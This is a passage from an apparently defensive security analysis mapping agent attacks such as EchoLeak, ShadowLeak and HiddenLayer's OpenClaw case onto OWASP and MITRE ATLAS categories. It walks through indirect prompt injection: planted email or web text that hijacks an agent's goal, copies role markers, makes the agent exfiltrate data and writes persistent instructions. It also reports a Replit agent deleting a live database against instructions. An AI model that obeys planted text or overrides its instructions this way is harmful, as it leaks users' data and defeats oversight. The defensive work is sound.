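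LLM02:2026 and LLM08:2026 overlap. EchoLeak could expose anything in the context window, which might include both a confidential email and the developer's instructions. Eric treats LLM02:2026 as the content that leaks and LLM08:2026 as a particularly common place for it to leak from. For LLM08:2026, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context, keep passwords and other secrets out of it, and never rely on it as the only control over who may do what, according to an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP.

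LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses can also apply. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, and many assistants use embeddings to find documents related to a question. The entry includes attacks that poison these search results. The EchoLeak email did this in a mild form by covering a range of office topics.

### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP relied on practitioners' votes for earlier editions. For 2026, it also collected 7,714 incidents involving LLMs, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Help Net Security, the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. DCOD adds that OWASP sorted the records automatically. The vote made up three quarters of each entry's weight and the incident data one quarter, because the project leads did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners'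 judgement.

The two sources agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure and also agreed on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Unbounded Consumption, which concerns attackers who run up a victim's computing costs, rose four places, from tenth to sixth, mainly because of the voters. That was a bigger climb than excessive agency's, which Invicti calls the biggest on the list.

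The rankings from the vote and from the incidents differed most for misinformation and prompt injection. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top by incidents, and it finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025. Prompt injection came first in the vote and kept first place on the list, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone.

The published weights do not fully explain that result. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged each entry's two ranks. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, would have scored

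0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5,

where a lower score is better. Sensitive information disclosure, if it came second on both counts, would have scored 2 and taken the lead. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than plain ranks. It may have used vote totals in which prompt injection had a very large lead, or the project leads may have allowed for what they regarded as a distortion in the data. Either way, the first place of LLM01:2026 reflects expert opinion almost entirely.

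### Why the record contains so few injections

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few clean exploits reach a public database. By this account, the count understates a risk that companies are spending money to contain. DCOD points more specifically to the filters companies place in front of their models.

This may well be part of the answer, but the incident data cannot confirm it. Incident databases do not record failed attacks, so the count would be the same whether defences had stopped thousands of attempts or nobody had tried. The explanation also fits vulnerability databases less well, because they record flaws even if no criminal has used them. EchoLeak, for example, has a record although Microsoft knew of no exploitation. Strong filters reduce successful attacks, but they reduce recorded flaws only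 if researchers can no longer find a way through, and researchers found ways past the safeguards in both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak.

Some prompt injections are probably recorded in the data under other categories. OWASP's diagram places prompt injection at the start of an attack and disclosure at the end, and people who report incidents tend to describe the end. If OWASP's sorting gave each record only one label, EchoLeak could be counted as a disclosure and not as an injection. The official record would not resolve which label to use, because it lists EchoLeak under a general injection weakness that also covers ordinary software. Similarly, if a planted instruction made an assistant recommend a company, a reader who saw only the bad advice would classify it as misinformation.

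The rankings give this reading some support. Misinformation and sensitive information disclosure, which both ranked high on incident counts, are impacts in OWASP's diagram. But there are exceptions, since excessive agency also ranked high and is an amplifier, while unbounded consumption is an impact that rose because of the voters. A recount that labeled each record by both cause and effect would show how many injections the first count missed.

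Under-reporting is likely too, because victims of an attack like EchoLeak or ShadowLeak would have had little chance of noticing the theft. Providers can also fix a hosted service without customers doing anything, so fewer people have reason to ask what happened.

But the count may be low because criminals rarely use prompt injection. Most well-documented zero-click cases are researchers' demonstrations, and an attacker who can still get in with a stolen password has little reason to develop a less predictable method. If so, prompt injection's first place on OWASP's list is a forecast of what will happen as companies give agents more access, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a measure of present losses.

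Of these explanations, misfiling and under-reporting have the most direct support, because the documented cases show how each would happen. The defence effect depends on blocked attacks, which the data does not include, so Invicti goes too far in concluding that low incident counts mean the defences are working. OWASP also treated its two large disagreements differently. It let the high count for misinformation raise that entry but explained away the low count for prompt injection. There is some reason for this, since missing records are easier to explain than surplus ones, but the choice shows how much the ranking still depends on judgement.

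### Tool misuse across three editions

OWASP has changed its treatment of tools more than a comparison of entry names would show. It wrote the 2023 list when developers were attaching plugins to chatbots, which let a model call outside services. Strategize Your Career's *AI Security* describes it as a list for the first wave of LLM products, concerned with insecure plugins, stolen models and users who trusted answers too much. Insecure Plugin Design, at number seven, covered plugins that accepted unchecked input or had weak access controls. Excessive Agency was a separate entry at number eight.

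The 2025 edition dropped the plugin entry and kept Excessive Agency as LLM06:2025, which became LLM03:2026 in 2026. The emphasis moved from defects in a tool to the decision to give the model that tool. The new emphasis fits zero-click attacks better, because the manager's mail connector can be free of defects. It checks its input, signs in correctly and sends exactly the message specified in the model's call.

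The content of the Excessive Agency entry changed little between 2025 and 2026, according to NTTデータ先端技術, which concludes that problems experts had already described were now appearing in real systems. OWASP put much of its new material about agents under prompt injection instead. Excessive Agency's rise to third place is therefore fairly easy to interpret, since the votes and incidents concerned much the same risk as before. The fall of Improper Output Handling is harder to interpret because that entry grew at the same time.

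LLM03:2026 still does not cover every misuse of a tool, because "excessive" means more than the task needs, and some tasks need dangerous tools. To find messages and answer customers, the manager's assistant must be able to search her mail and write to outside addresses. An attacker who uses those two functions to steal her bank details has misused tools that she had good reason to provide. If an assessor classed sending without her approval as excessive autonomy, almost any useful assistant would have the same flaw.

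OWASP handles this partly by limiting the LLM list to models that serve as components inside an application. In a passage quoted by Help Net Security, the project leads told readers that once a model has tools, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream consequences, "the risk moves to the OWASP Agentic Top 10". That separate list has its own entry for tool misuse. The office manager's assistant fits both descriptions, so a full OWASP classification of the attack on her needs both lists.

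## OWASP's list for agents: goal hijack and tool misuse

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario led the work. OWASP's LLM list already covered excessive agency, but they explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) that the project wanted to go deeper into the security of systems that plan and act on their own. They designed the entries to respond to known attacks and failures, and give EchoLeak as the example for the first. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies with contributing.

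### A component or an actor

The LLM list treats a model as a component that takes in text and returns text, and the developer has to decide what the rest of the application may do with that output. The agent list treats the model as an actor with tools, memory and authority delegated by a user. Rock Lambros, who later co-led the 2026 LLM list, said at the launch that agentic security concerns models that can "plan, persist, and delegate across tools and systems".

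A system needs very little autonomy to fall under OWASP's agent list. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed failures and vulnerabilities of AI agents and rates the autonomy each system showed. It gives Copilot the lowest of four ratings in the EchoLeak case, because Copilot answered an employee's question and had no continuing task. Yet OWASP uses EchoLeak to illustrate the top entry on its agent list.

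How much of the list applies to an agent depends on its autonomy. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides, places Microsoft 365 Copilot at the low end of an eight-step scale of exposure and gives three entries to concentrate on, compared with seven for an agent that a company builds for itself.

### The ten entries

Kumar and colleagues label their records with the list's entry numbers and set the minimum evidence a source must contain for each entry. The table paraphrases their rules, which are easier to apply to a case than a general definition.

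| Entry | Name | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent's objective, decisions or course of action |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its granted privileges |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone abuses credentials, delegated authority or inherited privileges |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, package, model or other outside component is hostile or compromised |
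| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Code or commands run where they should not have been able to |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted stored or retrievable context affects later reasoning or actions |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone alters, fakes or intercepts a message between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A fault spreads across agents, sessions or workflows |
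| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful step |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended purpose |

Some of OWASP's launch material calls ASI01 "Agent Behavior Hijack", but it is the same entry.

### Telling goal hijack from tool misuse

In a goal hijack (ASI01), an attacker uses text that an agent reads to replace the agent's goal. In Sotiropoulos's scenario, an attacker adds an email with hidden instructions to an existing thread. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot instead gathers earlier messages and attachments and emails them outside the company. He calls this a variant of EchoLeak, which changed the agent's goal in the same way but leaked the data through an image.

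Tool misuse (ASI02) concerns how an agent uses tools it has permission to call. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts plain-language requests, such as to delete old records and report the result. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat current records as old, so it deletes them. It then uses its email tool to send the report and the affected data to an outside address. The agent has permission for every step, so software that checks only tool permissions would allow the whole sequence.

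Many attacks involve both goal hijack (ASI01) and tool misuse (ASI02), but either can occur alone. Only goal hijack requires an attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges as causes of tool misuse, alongside poisoned input. For example, if the office manager asks her assistant to tidy her inbox and it deletes a contract, that is tool misuse without goal hijack. Goal hijack occurs alone when hidden text makes the assistant write a misleading summary, with no further tool call. The theft of her bank details involved both, since the assistant took on a task she never set and used her mail tools to complete it.

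*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) offers a stricter test for ASI01, written as a rule for auditors. It has three conditions:

1. The agent's goal departs from the user's original request or goes beyond it.
2. The auditor can trace that change to untrusted input, poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message from another agent.
3. The agent's later decisions and actions follow from the changed goal.

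An auditor can apply this only if the software recorded what the agent read and why it took each step. A log of tool calls alone would show that the agent sent an email but not which message prompted it.

### When only one argument changes

The two entries are hardest to separate when an attacker changes a single argument, which is a value passed to the tool in a call. For example, the manager asks her assistant to send a signed quote to a customer. The assistant opens their email thread to find the customer's address and finds a planted instruction to use a different one. It then calls the right tool with the right attachment but the wrong recipient.

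Under the auditors' rule this is not a goal hijack, because the assistant is still trying to send the quote to the customer. Kumar and colleagues' broader wording includes an agent's decisions as well as its objective, so both ASI01 and ASI02 would apply. Sotiropoulos puts an attacker's influence over arguments under ASI02, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) also places parameter injection there. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI01* lists crafted arguments under goal hijack, though these are arguments that lead the agent to use tools it was not supposed to use.

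ASI02 is the better first label here because a safeguard that checks the recipient could stop the email, for example by holding any message to an address the manager has never used. Comparing the assistant's task with the manager's request would not stop it, since the two match. ASI01 is the second label, to record that an attacker caused the error.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, finds that an attack through a tool requires that the tool be present and that the model control its parameters. Another remedy, then, is to remove the second condition. A developer could let the model choose only which customer should receive the quote, and have conventional software look up the address in the firm's records. The attacker might still get the assistant to pick the wrong customer, but could no longer supply an address.

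If the planted text instead told the assistant to send the bank details along with the quote, the labels should be reversed, with ASI01 first, because the assistant would have acquired a new task. The attacker could also avoid giving an instruction and just state that the customer's address has changed. A detector that looks for commands might miss this, since a genuine customer could write the same sentence.

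### How a zero-click attack reaches other entries

**Identity and privilege (ASI03).** ASI03 fits better than ASI02 when authority has spread further than anyone intended. ASI02 covers an agent that stays within its granted privileges. Without that distinction, almost every zero-click theft could look like privilege abuse, because an attacker who hijacks the manager's assistant can use her access. In Sotiropoulos's example of ASI03, a coding assistant's powerful GitHub access token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover. An attacker's request to the second agent can then make a private code repository public.

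**A poisoned tool (ASI04)** carries the attack itself, for instance in the tool description that the model reads. An attack is difficult to classify when the tool is genuine but returns text written by a stranger. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give an exploit of GitHub's MCP connector as their example of ASI04. Kumar and colleagues, however, require a component that is hostile, compromised or tampered with. A genuine connector that passes on a malicious issue report is none of these, so under their rule the attack would be a goal hijack. The distinction affects the response, because replacing or re-verifying a genuine connector would not stop the attack.

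**Code execution (ASI05).** Planted text can lead an agent to run a program. Sotiropoulos describes a demonstration against Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, in which a routine task led the agent to an attacker's web page. The page contained instructions to download and run a script. The script ran inside a container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the computer, and then escaped through a configuration error. ASI05 clearly covers the escape, but it is less clear whether it covers a coding agent that runs a malicious command using a tool its developer provided for that purpose. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, that case seems to belong in ASI02, because the agent was supposed to be able to run commands that way.

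**Poisoned memory (ASI06).** *Bad Memory* (2026) compares injection into an agent's memory to stored cross-site scripting, in which a website saves an attacker's code and later serves it to visitors' browsers, which run it. It compares ordinary indirect injection to reflected cross-site scripting, in which the code affects only the request that carries it. *Bad Memory* also finds that OWASP's list concentrates on attacks within one session and has no method for testing whether an injection persists.

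ASI06 is also loosely defined. Sotiropoulos includes poisoned context windows, and every indirect injection puts text in a context window, so ASI06 would apply to every ASI01 attack that uses retrieved text. The category is more informative if assessors reserve it for text that persists after the task in which the agent first read it.

**Rogue agents (ASI10).** Most hijacked agents do what the attacker asks and then return to normal, so it isn't useful to call them rogue. In OWASP's main example, which involves no attacker, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a change freeze, despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. But Sotiropoulos lists repeated injections among the causes of rogue behaviour, so a zero-click attack could lead to ASI10 if the agent kept acting harmfully after the planted text was gone.

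### Least agency and the main mitigations

The agent list introduces the principle of least agency, which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. It extends the older principle of least privilege, which limits what a program can access. An agent with access to only one mailbox might satisfy least privilege but still have too much freedom to decide what to send from it.

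Some tasks don't need an agent. If the manager wants only a morning summary, conventional software can fetch the overnight mail and give it to a model that has no tools. Hidden text could still distort the summary, but it could not make the model search for bank details. LLM03:2026 makes a similar point about excessive autonomy.

The mitigations for ASI01 are meant to keep untrusted text from setting the agent's goals. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* recommends structurally separating untrusted content from trusted instructions and having the user reconfirm the instructions when necessary. Current models cannot guarantee that separation, for the reasons David C gives. Sotiropoulos adds screening of incoming text and signed goals, so that software could detect a changed goal. Signed goals would not catch the misdirected quote, because the goal in that case never changes.

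For ASI02, Sotiropoulos recommends narrow tool scopes, sandboxing (running a tool where it can do limited damage) and approval for individual actions. He also advises companies to watch for unexpected tool use and new communication partners, and to log where each piece of information came from. Such monitoring should catch the first email to an unfamiliar address. But an alert after the assistant has sent the bank details helps only with the investigation, so the system has to check the address before the assistant calls the email tool.

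The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits both OWASP lists with turning scattered research into categories that teams can test, but says they lack detail about how attacks appear in practice and are hard to convert into controls. Cisco was presenting its own framework, but the signed goals and the single changed argument support the second criticism, since a team could adopt a sensible measure for ASI01 and still leave a closely related attack open.

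### Scoring with AIVSS

An entry's rank does not measure the severity of a particular flaw. ASI01 could describe an assistant that writes a biased summary or one that empties a company's bank account. OWASP has a separate project for scoring severity, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Sotiropoulos and colleagues present the agent list as a shared vocabulary that maps to AIVSS. A team would use the list to name the weakness and AIVSS to score it.

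The AIVSS scoring system is still a draft. Kumar and colleagues cite version 0.8, from 2026, and use the ASI codes only as a search index, not as severity scores. An AIVSS score would also depend on judgement, as the two CVSS scores for EchoLeak did.

### The Agent Control Standard

In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard (ACS) as a donation. According to Forkast, the standard originated with the security company Zenity, whose chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, also co-leads AIVSS. The standard addresses how to move from naming a risk to stopping an action.

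OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes hooks that an agent platform would expose, and policies that a company could enforce through them while the agent runs. A hook is a point where the software pauses and lets another program intervene. NHIMG's *Agent Control Standard v0.1.0 exposes the runtime governance gap* gives several examples: the start of a session, tool calls, reading and writing memory, and the creation of a subordinate agent. According to the Agent Control Standard repository, a separate "Guardian Agent" can permit, deny or modify the action at these points. The platform also records each step and keeps a current inventory of the agent's models, tools and memory stores.

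With a hook on tool calls, the manager's firm could hold every email to an unknown recipient, regardless of why the model wrote it. The main advantage of a common standard is that the firm could apply the same policy to another supplier's agent. Stopping a leak like EchoLeak's would require a hook where the software displays the answer, and NHIMG's examples do not include one. Planted text might also influence the guardian if it used a language model to judge each action, a risk that fixed rules would avoid.

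The standard is at an early stage. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates its public release, as version 0.1.0, to 27 May 2026. Fogel's employer, Pillar, is a founding contributor and is adopting the standard in its own products. According to the roadmap in a copy of the ACS repository, which may lag behind the original, version 3 is scheduled to include a working agent that supports denial and modification, along with the same functions for MCP and for A2A, a protocol agents use to exchange messages. Earlier versions focus on instrumentation and a sample guardian. On that schedule, companies could observe agents through the standard well before they could rely on it to block a harmful call.

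Competing efforts could also slow its adoption. Forkast reports that OWASP, NIST and an industry foundation are developing rules for agents without formal coordination. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* has a similar scope and the same initials, so buyers need to ask which one a supplier means when it claims to "support ACS".

### One attack, several labels

A common objection to the agent list is that a single injection can fall under four or five entries. In the manager's case, the theft falls under ASI01 and ASI02. ASI03 also applies if the mail tool signs in with an administrator's account, ASI06 if the assistant saves the planted instruction for later, and ASI04 if the text arrived through a compromised connector.

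In Kumar and colleagues' registry, overlap seems normal but usually smaller than that. They gave 964 codes to the 451 records within the list's scope, an average of 2.14 each. Of these, 350 had more than one code, averaging about 2.5. The figures partly reflect the coding method, since rules supplied all the codes for 175 records. Agreement between reviewers working separately would be a better test of the list than the number of codes per record, but the registry can't be used to measure it because the second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels.

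OWASP treats its lists as complementary. At the launch of the agent list, Steve Wilson said that the LLM list would remain a core resource and that aligning the two was essential. The 2026 LLM edition maps its entries to the agent list. A team can therefore describe an attack with three labels, each pointing to a different fix: LLM01:2026 for how planted text entered the model, ASI01 for how that text affected the agent's goal, and ASI02 for the harmful tool call.

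Reading the lists together works well for a team that wants to fix a system. It works less well for anyone who wants to count attacks, because it adds labels, and two organisations could record the same incident under different ones. Kumar and colleagues handle this by putting the dominant code first and recording the reason for every assignment, which other organisations could also do. But codes ordered this way still don't show the sequence of events. An incident coded ASI01, ASI02 and ASI06 might be a theft that also left an instruction in memory, or a theft caused by an instruction already there.

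## MITRE ATLAS: the attack as a sequence of techniques

Case studies in MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) list the steps of an attack in order. ATLAS entries describe attackers' actions, such as planting text or using an agent's tools to send data out, while OWASP's mostly describe weaknesses in a system. MITRE draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security groups and red teams, which attack systems to test them.

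### The structure of ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how intruders behave in conventional computer systems. Both are matrices. Each column is a tactic, the attacker's aim at one stage, and the entries under it are techniques, or ways to pursue that aim. For example, exfiltration is a tactic, and making an agent email data to an outsider is a technique. Some techniques divide into more specific sub-techniques. ATLAS also contains mitigations against particular techniques and case studies of whole attacks. Attackers can skip columns or return to them, and one technique can serve two tactics, so only a case study shows the order of events.

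Most of the tactics come from ATT&CK. In October 2021, MITRE (2021) counted 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, along with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 15 case studies. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), also has 16 tactics, and 14 of them link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers gaining some way to use or examine a model, and AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a substitute model to practise on.

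MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives fuller totals for version 5.0.0, dated September 2025: 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. The catalogue has grown since. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with industry, begun in 2024, had helped develop or expand at least 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies by April 2026. Some of these may already be in the September 2025 totals, so adding the two sets could count entries twice. MITRE now publishes a release every month, so a team that records an ATLAS label should also record which release it came from.

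The inherited tactic definitions do not always fit an attack on an agent. The July 2026 release still describes exfiltration as stealing "AI artifacts or other information about the AI system" and execution as running malicious code. But the office manager's bank details are not information about her assistant, and the hidden text in the price list is not code in the usual sense. The techniques under these tactics are mostly newer and fit better.

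ATLAS can also lag behind ATT&CK, its parent framework. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, ATT&CK has split its Defense Evasion tactic. ATLAS still had the undivided tactic in July, so a team that combines records from both has to decide for itself which of ATT&CK's newer tactics applies.

### What the maturity rating measures

With version 5.0.0, MITRE added a maturity rating that records how well the evidence supports each technique. It has three levels:

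- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or against a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a hostile actor has used it in a real incident.

The rating depends on what someone has documented, which can differ from what attackers do. In the July 2026 release, MITRE rates the use of technical blogs to learn about a target as only Feasible, although attackers almost certainly read them. One recorded incident is enough for a Realized rating, so the rating doesn't show how often criminals use a technique.

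### A mailbox theft in ATLAS terms

ATLAS has a technique for each step of the attack on the office manager's mailbox, and one for something the attacker might do beforehand.

| Step | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker checks whether an AI agent handles the firm's mail | Reconnaissance | Active Scanning (AML.T0006) |
| The price list reaches the mailbox | Initial Access | Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application |
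| The model follows the hidden text | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), indirect form |
| The assistant runs a search for the attacker | Execution and Privilege Escalation | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) |
| The search returns the bank details | Collection | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001) |
| The assistant emails the details out | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) |

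**Reconnaissance.** An attacker can find out with little effort whether a mailbox is worth attacking. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (data file, version 5.1.0) describes attackers who email an organisation's service addresses and check the replies for signs that an agent wrote them. It rates this technique, Active Scanning, as Realized, but the rating covers all kinds of scanning, not specifically these emails.

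**Prompt injection.** MITRE divides LLM Prompt Injection into direct, indirect and triggered forms. The first two follow the usual distinction between text an attacker types and text an attacker plants. In the third, an event or user action triggers text already in the victim's environment. If the manager's assistant processed each email on arrival, without waiting for her morning request, the attack would be a triggered injection and meet the strictest definition of zero-click. Because a user's action can also be the trigger, the label alone does not establish that the user did nothing.

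**Tool invocation.** MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers an attacker who uses access to an agent to call its tools. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS data, lists it under both Execution and Privilege Escalation. It can count as escalation because an agent may have tools that people cannot use directly. The man who sent the price list could search the manager's mail only through her assistant.

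**Collection.** MITRE's *AI Agent Tools* sub-technique covers prompting an AI service to retrieve data through its tools. GeminiJack fits better under another sub-technique, *RAG Databases*, which covers collecting data from the document stores that retrieval-augmented generation searches.

**Exfiltration.** MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers data sent out in a tool's input, such as the body of an email, the text of a document or an entry in a customer database. ShadowLeak does not fit perfectly, because the definition refers to tools that can perform "write operations" and ShadowLeak's agent sent the data by opening a web page. This is still the best label, because the data reached the attacker's server inside a tool's input.

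ATLAS has a separate exfiltration technique, LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077), for leaks through an image in the assistant's answer. OWASP similarly distinguishes improper output handling from excessive agency.

Other agent techniques apply when the attacker wants more than a single theft. AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) and AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) both fall under Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold. Context Poisoning has separate sub-techniques for an agent's long-term memory and for a single conversation thread; OWASP's entry for memory and context poisoning separates the two less clearly. Tool Poisoning covers an attacker who alters a harmless tool that the agent already uses. Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) would apply if the hidden text made the assistant delete the manager's mail.

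### How agents entered the catalogue

Most of these techniques are recent. MITRE developed the agent techniques in version 5.0.0 with Zenity, the company behind the AgentFlayer demonstration. These techniques included context poisoning, collection through agent tools, exfiltration through agent tools and triggered prompt injection. MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation but kept its number, AML.T0053. In 2026, OWASP instead kept most of its names and changed the numbers. To identify an old label, a reader therefore needs its number if it comes from ATLAS, or the edition year if it comes from OWASP.

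Some of the additions concern what an attacker learns about an agent before using it. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* (AML.T0084.001) covers finding out which tools an agent has, including any that could send data out, such as email. Radware's researchers did much the same with ChatGPT.

In October 2025, MITRE created a Lateral Movement tactic, which covers attackers moving from one part of an AI system to another. According to its description, agents often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts, which makes them attractive targets. Zenity presents the first update of 2026 as a response to agents that act across tools, identities and memory. By July, the data file also had separate labels for techniques that apply to predictive, generative and agentic AI.

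### HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that runs on its user's computer. It can manage calendars, browse the web, run system commands and connect to messaging services such as WhatsApp. McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* that it gained more than 100,000 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub soon after its release in late 2025. They work for HiddenLayer, an AI security company, and published an attack on OpenClaw on 3 February 2026. MITRE had catalogued the attack as case study AML.CS0051 by 9 February.

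MITRE (2026) investigated this attack and three others on OpenClaw, and combined their techniques in one table. Matching the table and the ATLAS tactics to HiddenLayer's attack gives roughly this sequence:

1. The attacker prepares a web page that contains instructions for the agent. This belongs under Resource Development, the tactic of getting ready for an attack.
2. OpenClaw reads the page. The closest entry is Drive-by Compromise, under Initial Access. In conventional security, this term describes a person whose computer picks up malicious code from a website, but here the agent is the visitor.
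3. The model follows the instructions, which is indirect prompt injection under Execution. The text imitates the markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model, so the model mistakes a stranger's words for part of its own setup.
4. The model calls a tool that can run any command, and the user receives no request for approval. This is AI Agent Tool Invocation.
5. The command runs a script that adds the attacker's instructions to the agent's future system prompts. The aim is Persistence, and AI Agent Context Poisoning is the nearest technique.
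6. The agent obtains new orders from the attacker's server. This is Command and Control, the tactic of directing a system after compromising it.

The official record is more detailed. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* lists 18 steps and 17 techniques. It labels the case an exercise, meaning researchers carried it out and no real victim is on record.

The third step exposes another weakness of role labels. The model reads them as text, so an attacker may be able to copy them. The fifth step makes the attack outlast the conversation, because the software loads the planted instructions into every new session.

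The three other cases began differently. A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet and could give the agents orders through their chat windows. Another demonstration hid a malicious prompt in a skill, an add-on that users download to extend OpenClaw. A third attack took over the computer of a user who clicked a link.

MITRE compared the four cases to find recurring techniques, which Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". They include direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. The comparison is a good use of ATLAS because a company that protects the configuration file, for example, hinders several attacks at once. The cases show what has worked against OpenClaw, but because all four came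 from researchers, they are little evidence of what criminals rely on.

MITRE also used maturity to estimate likelihood in the investigation, although the rating cannot support that use. It described seven techniques as new and unique to OpenClaw, but also stated that others had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. These claims seem to conflict, unless "new" means only that ATLAS had not listed the techniques before.

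### User Execution and zero-click attacks

ATLAS has a technique called User Execution, which covers attacks that depend on the victim doing something, such as opening a file. MITRE also uses it in case studies where nobody clicked anything, so readers cannot reliably identify zero-click attacks by looking for case studies without a User Execution step.

MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0011.002), a form of User Execution, applies when a victim invokes a poisoned tool while using an agent. The victim may have only asked a question and let the agent choose the tool. Likewise, the OpenClaw table lists User Execution: Malicious Link but describes links that the AI agent opens. The entry may be there because the table includes the one-click attack, but the description would fit an agent that followed a link by itself.

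A case study that lists no user action does not necessarily describe a zero-click attack, because its author may have treated the user's request as background and left it out. ATLAS has no equivalent of CVSS's User Interaction metric, so a team that needs to distinguish zero-click from one-click attacks should record what the user did.

The OpenClaw attack shows why it is worth recording how the agent reached the malicious page. If the agent found HiddenLayer's page during its own search, the attack was zero-click. If the user gave the agent the address and asked for a summary, the user chose the attacker's page but didn't open it. Both versions could have the same list of ATLAS techniques.

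### Mitigations

MITRE's OpenClaw table links each technique to a maturity level and to mitigations. The rows most relevant to planted text are these, with the names of some mitigations shortened:

| Technique | Maturity | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection | Demonstrated | Generative AI Guardrails; Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Demonstrated | Generative AI Guardrails; AI Telemetry Logging; Memory Hardening; Segmentation of AI Agent Components; Privileged and Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration |
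| Data from AI Services | Demonstrated | Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Realized | Human approval; guardrails; limits on tool calls after the agent reads untrusted data |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Demonstrated | Tool permissions; guardrails; limits on tool calls after the agent reads untrusted data; human approval |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated | Still under investigation |

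PromptRiskDB lists AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration (AML.M0028) as a mitigation for AI Agent Tool Invocation. Under this mitigation, a tool inherits the access rights of the user or agent that calls it. This stops an attacker from reaching other people's mailboxes, but the attacker can still reach the manager's.

The most useful measure in the table is to restrict tool calls once an agent has read untrusted data. Like the limit on privileges that David C recommends, it works even if the attack goes unrecognised, so it would still protect the manager if the model obeyed the hidden text. Guardrails inspect a model's inputs or outputs and can miss an instruction that looks ordinary.

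For collection, the table lists only human approval, which suits rare actions better than frequent ones like searching mail. Checking outgoing messages would interrupt the manager less often and still prevent the loss.

The single Realized rating, for exfiltration through agent tools, does not prove that a criminal has stolen data with a planted email. MITRE's definition of the technique covers both legitimate tools that an attacker misuses through prompt injection and tools that were malicious from the start, so one incident with a malicious tool would be enough for the rating. The same table rates prompt injection as only Demonstrated.

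MITRE has done less to connect agent techniques with technical defences in D3FEND, its catalogue of defensive methods. D3FEND links attacks to defences through the files, messages and other "artifacts" that both involve, but its pages for agent tool invocation, collection through agent tools and data destruction list no artifacts yet.

### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues describe a seven-stage kill chain that uses many ATLAS terms, sometimes with different meanings. They call the attacks "promptware" because the prompts behave like malicious software.

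| Promptware stage | Meaning | Closest ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the context window | Initial Access, then Execution |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past limits from its training or its developer | Privilege Escalation |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model examine its own tools and data | Discovery |
| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | Persistence |
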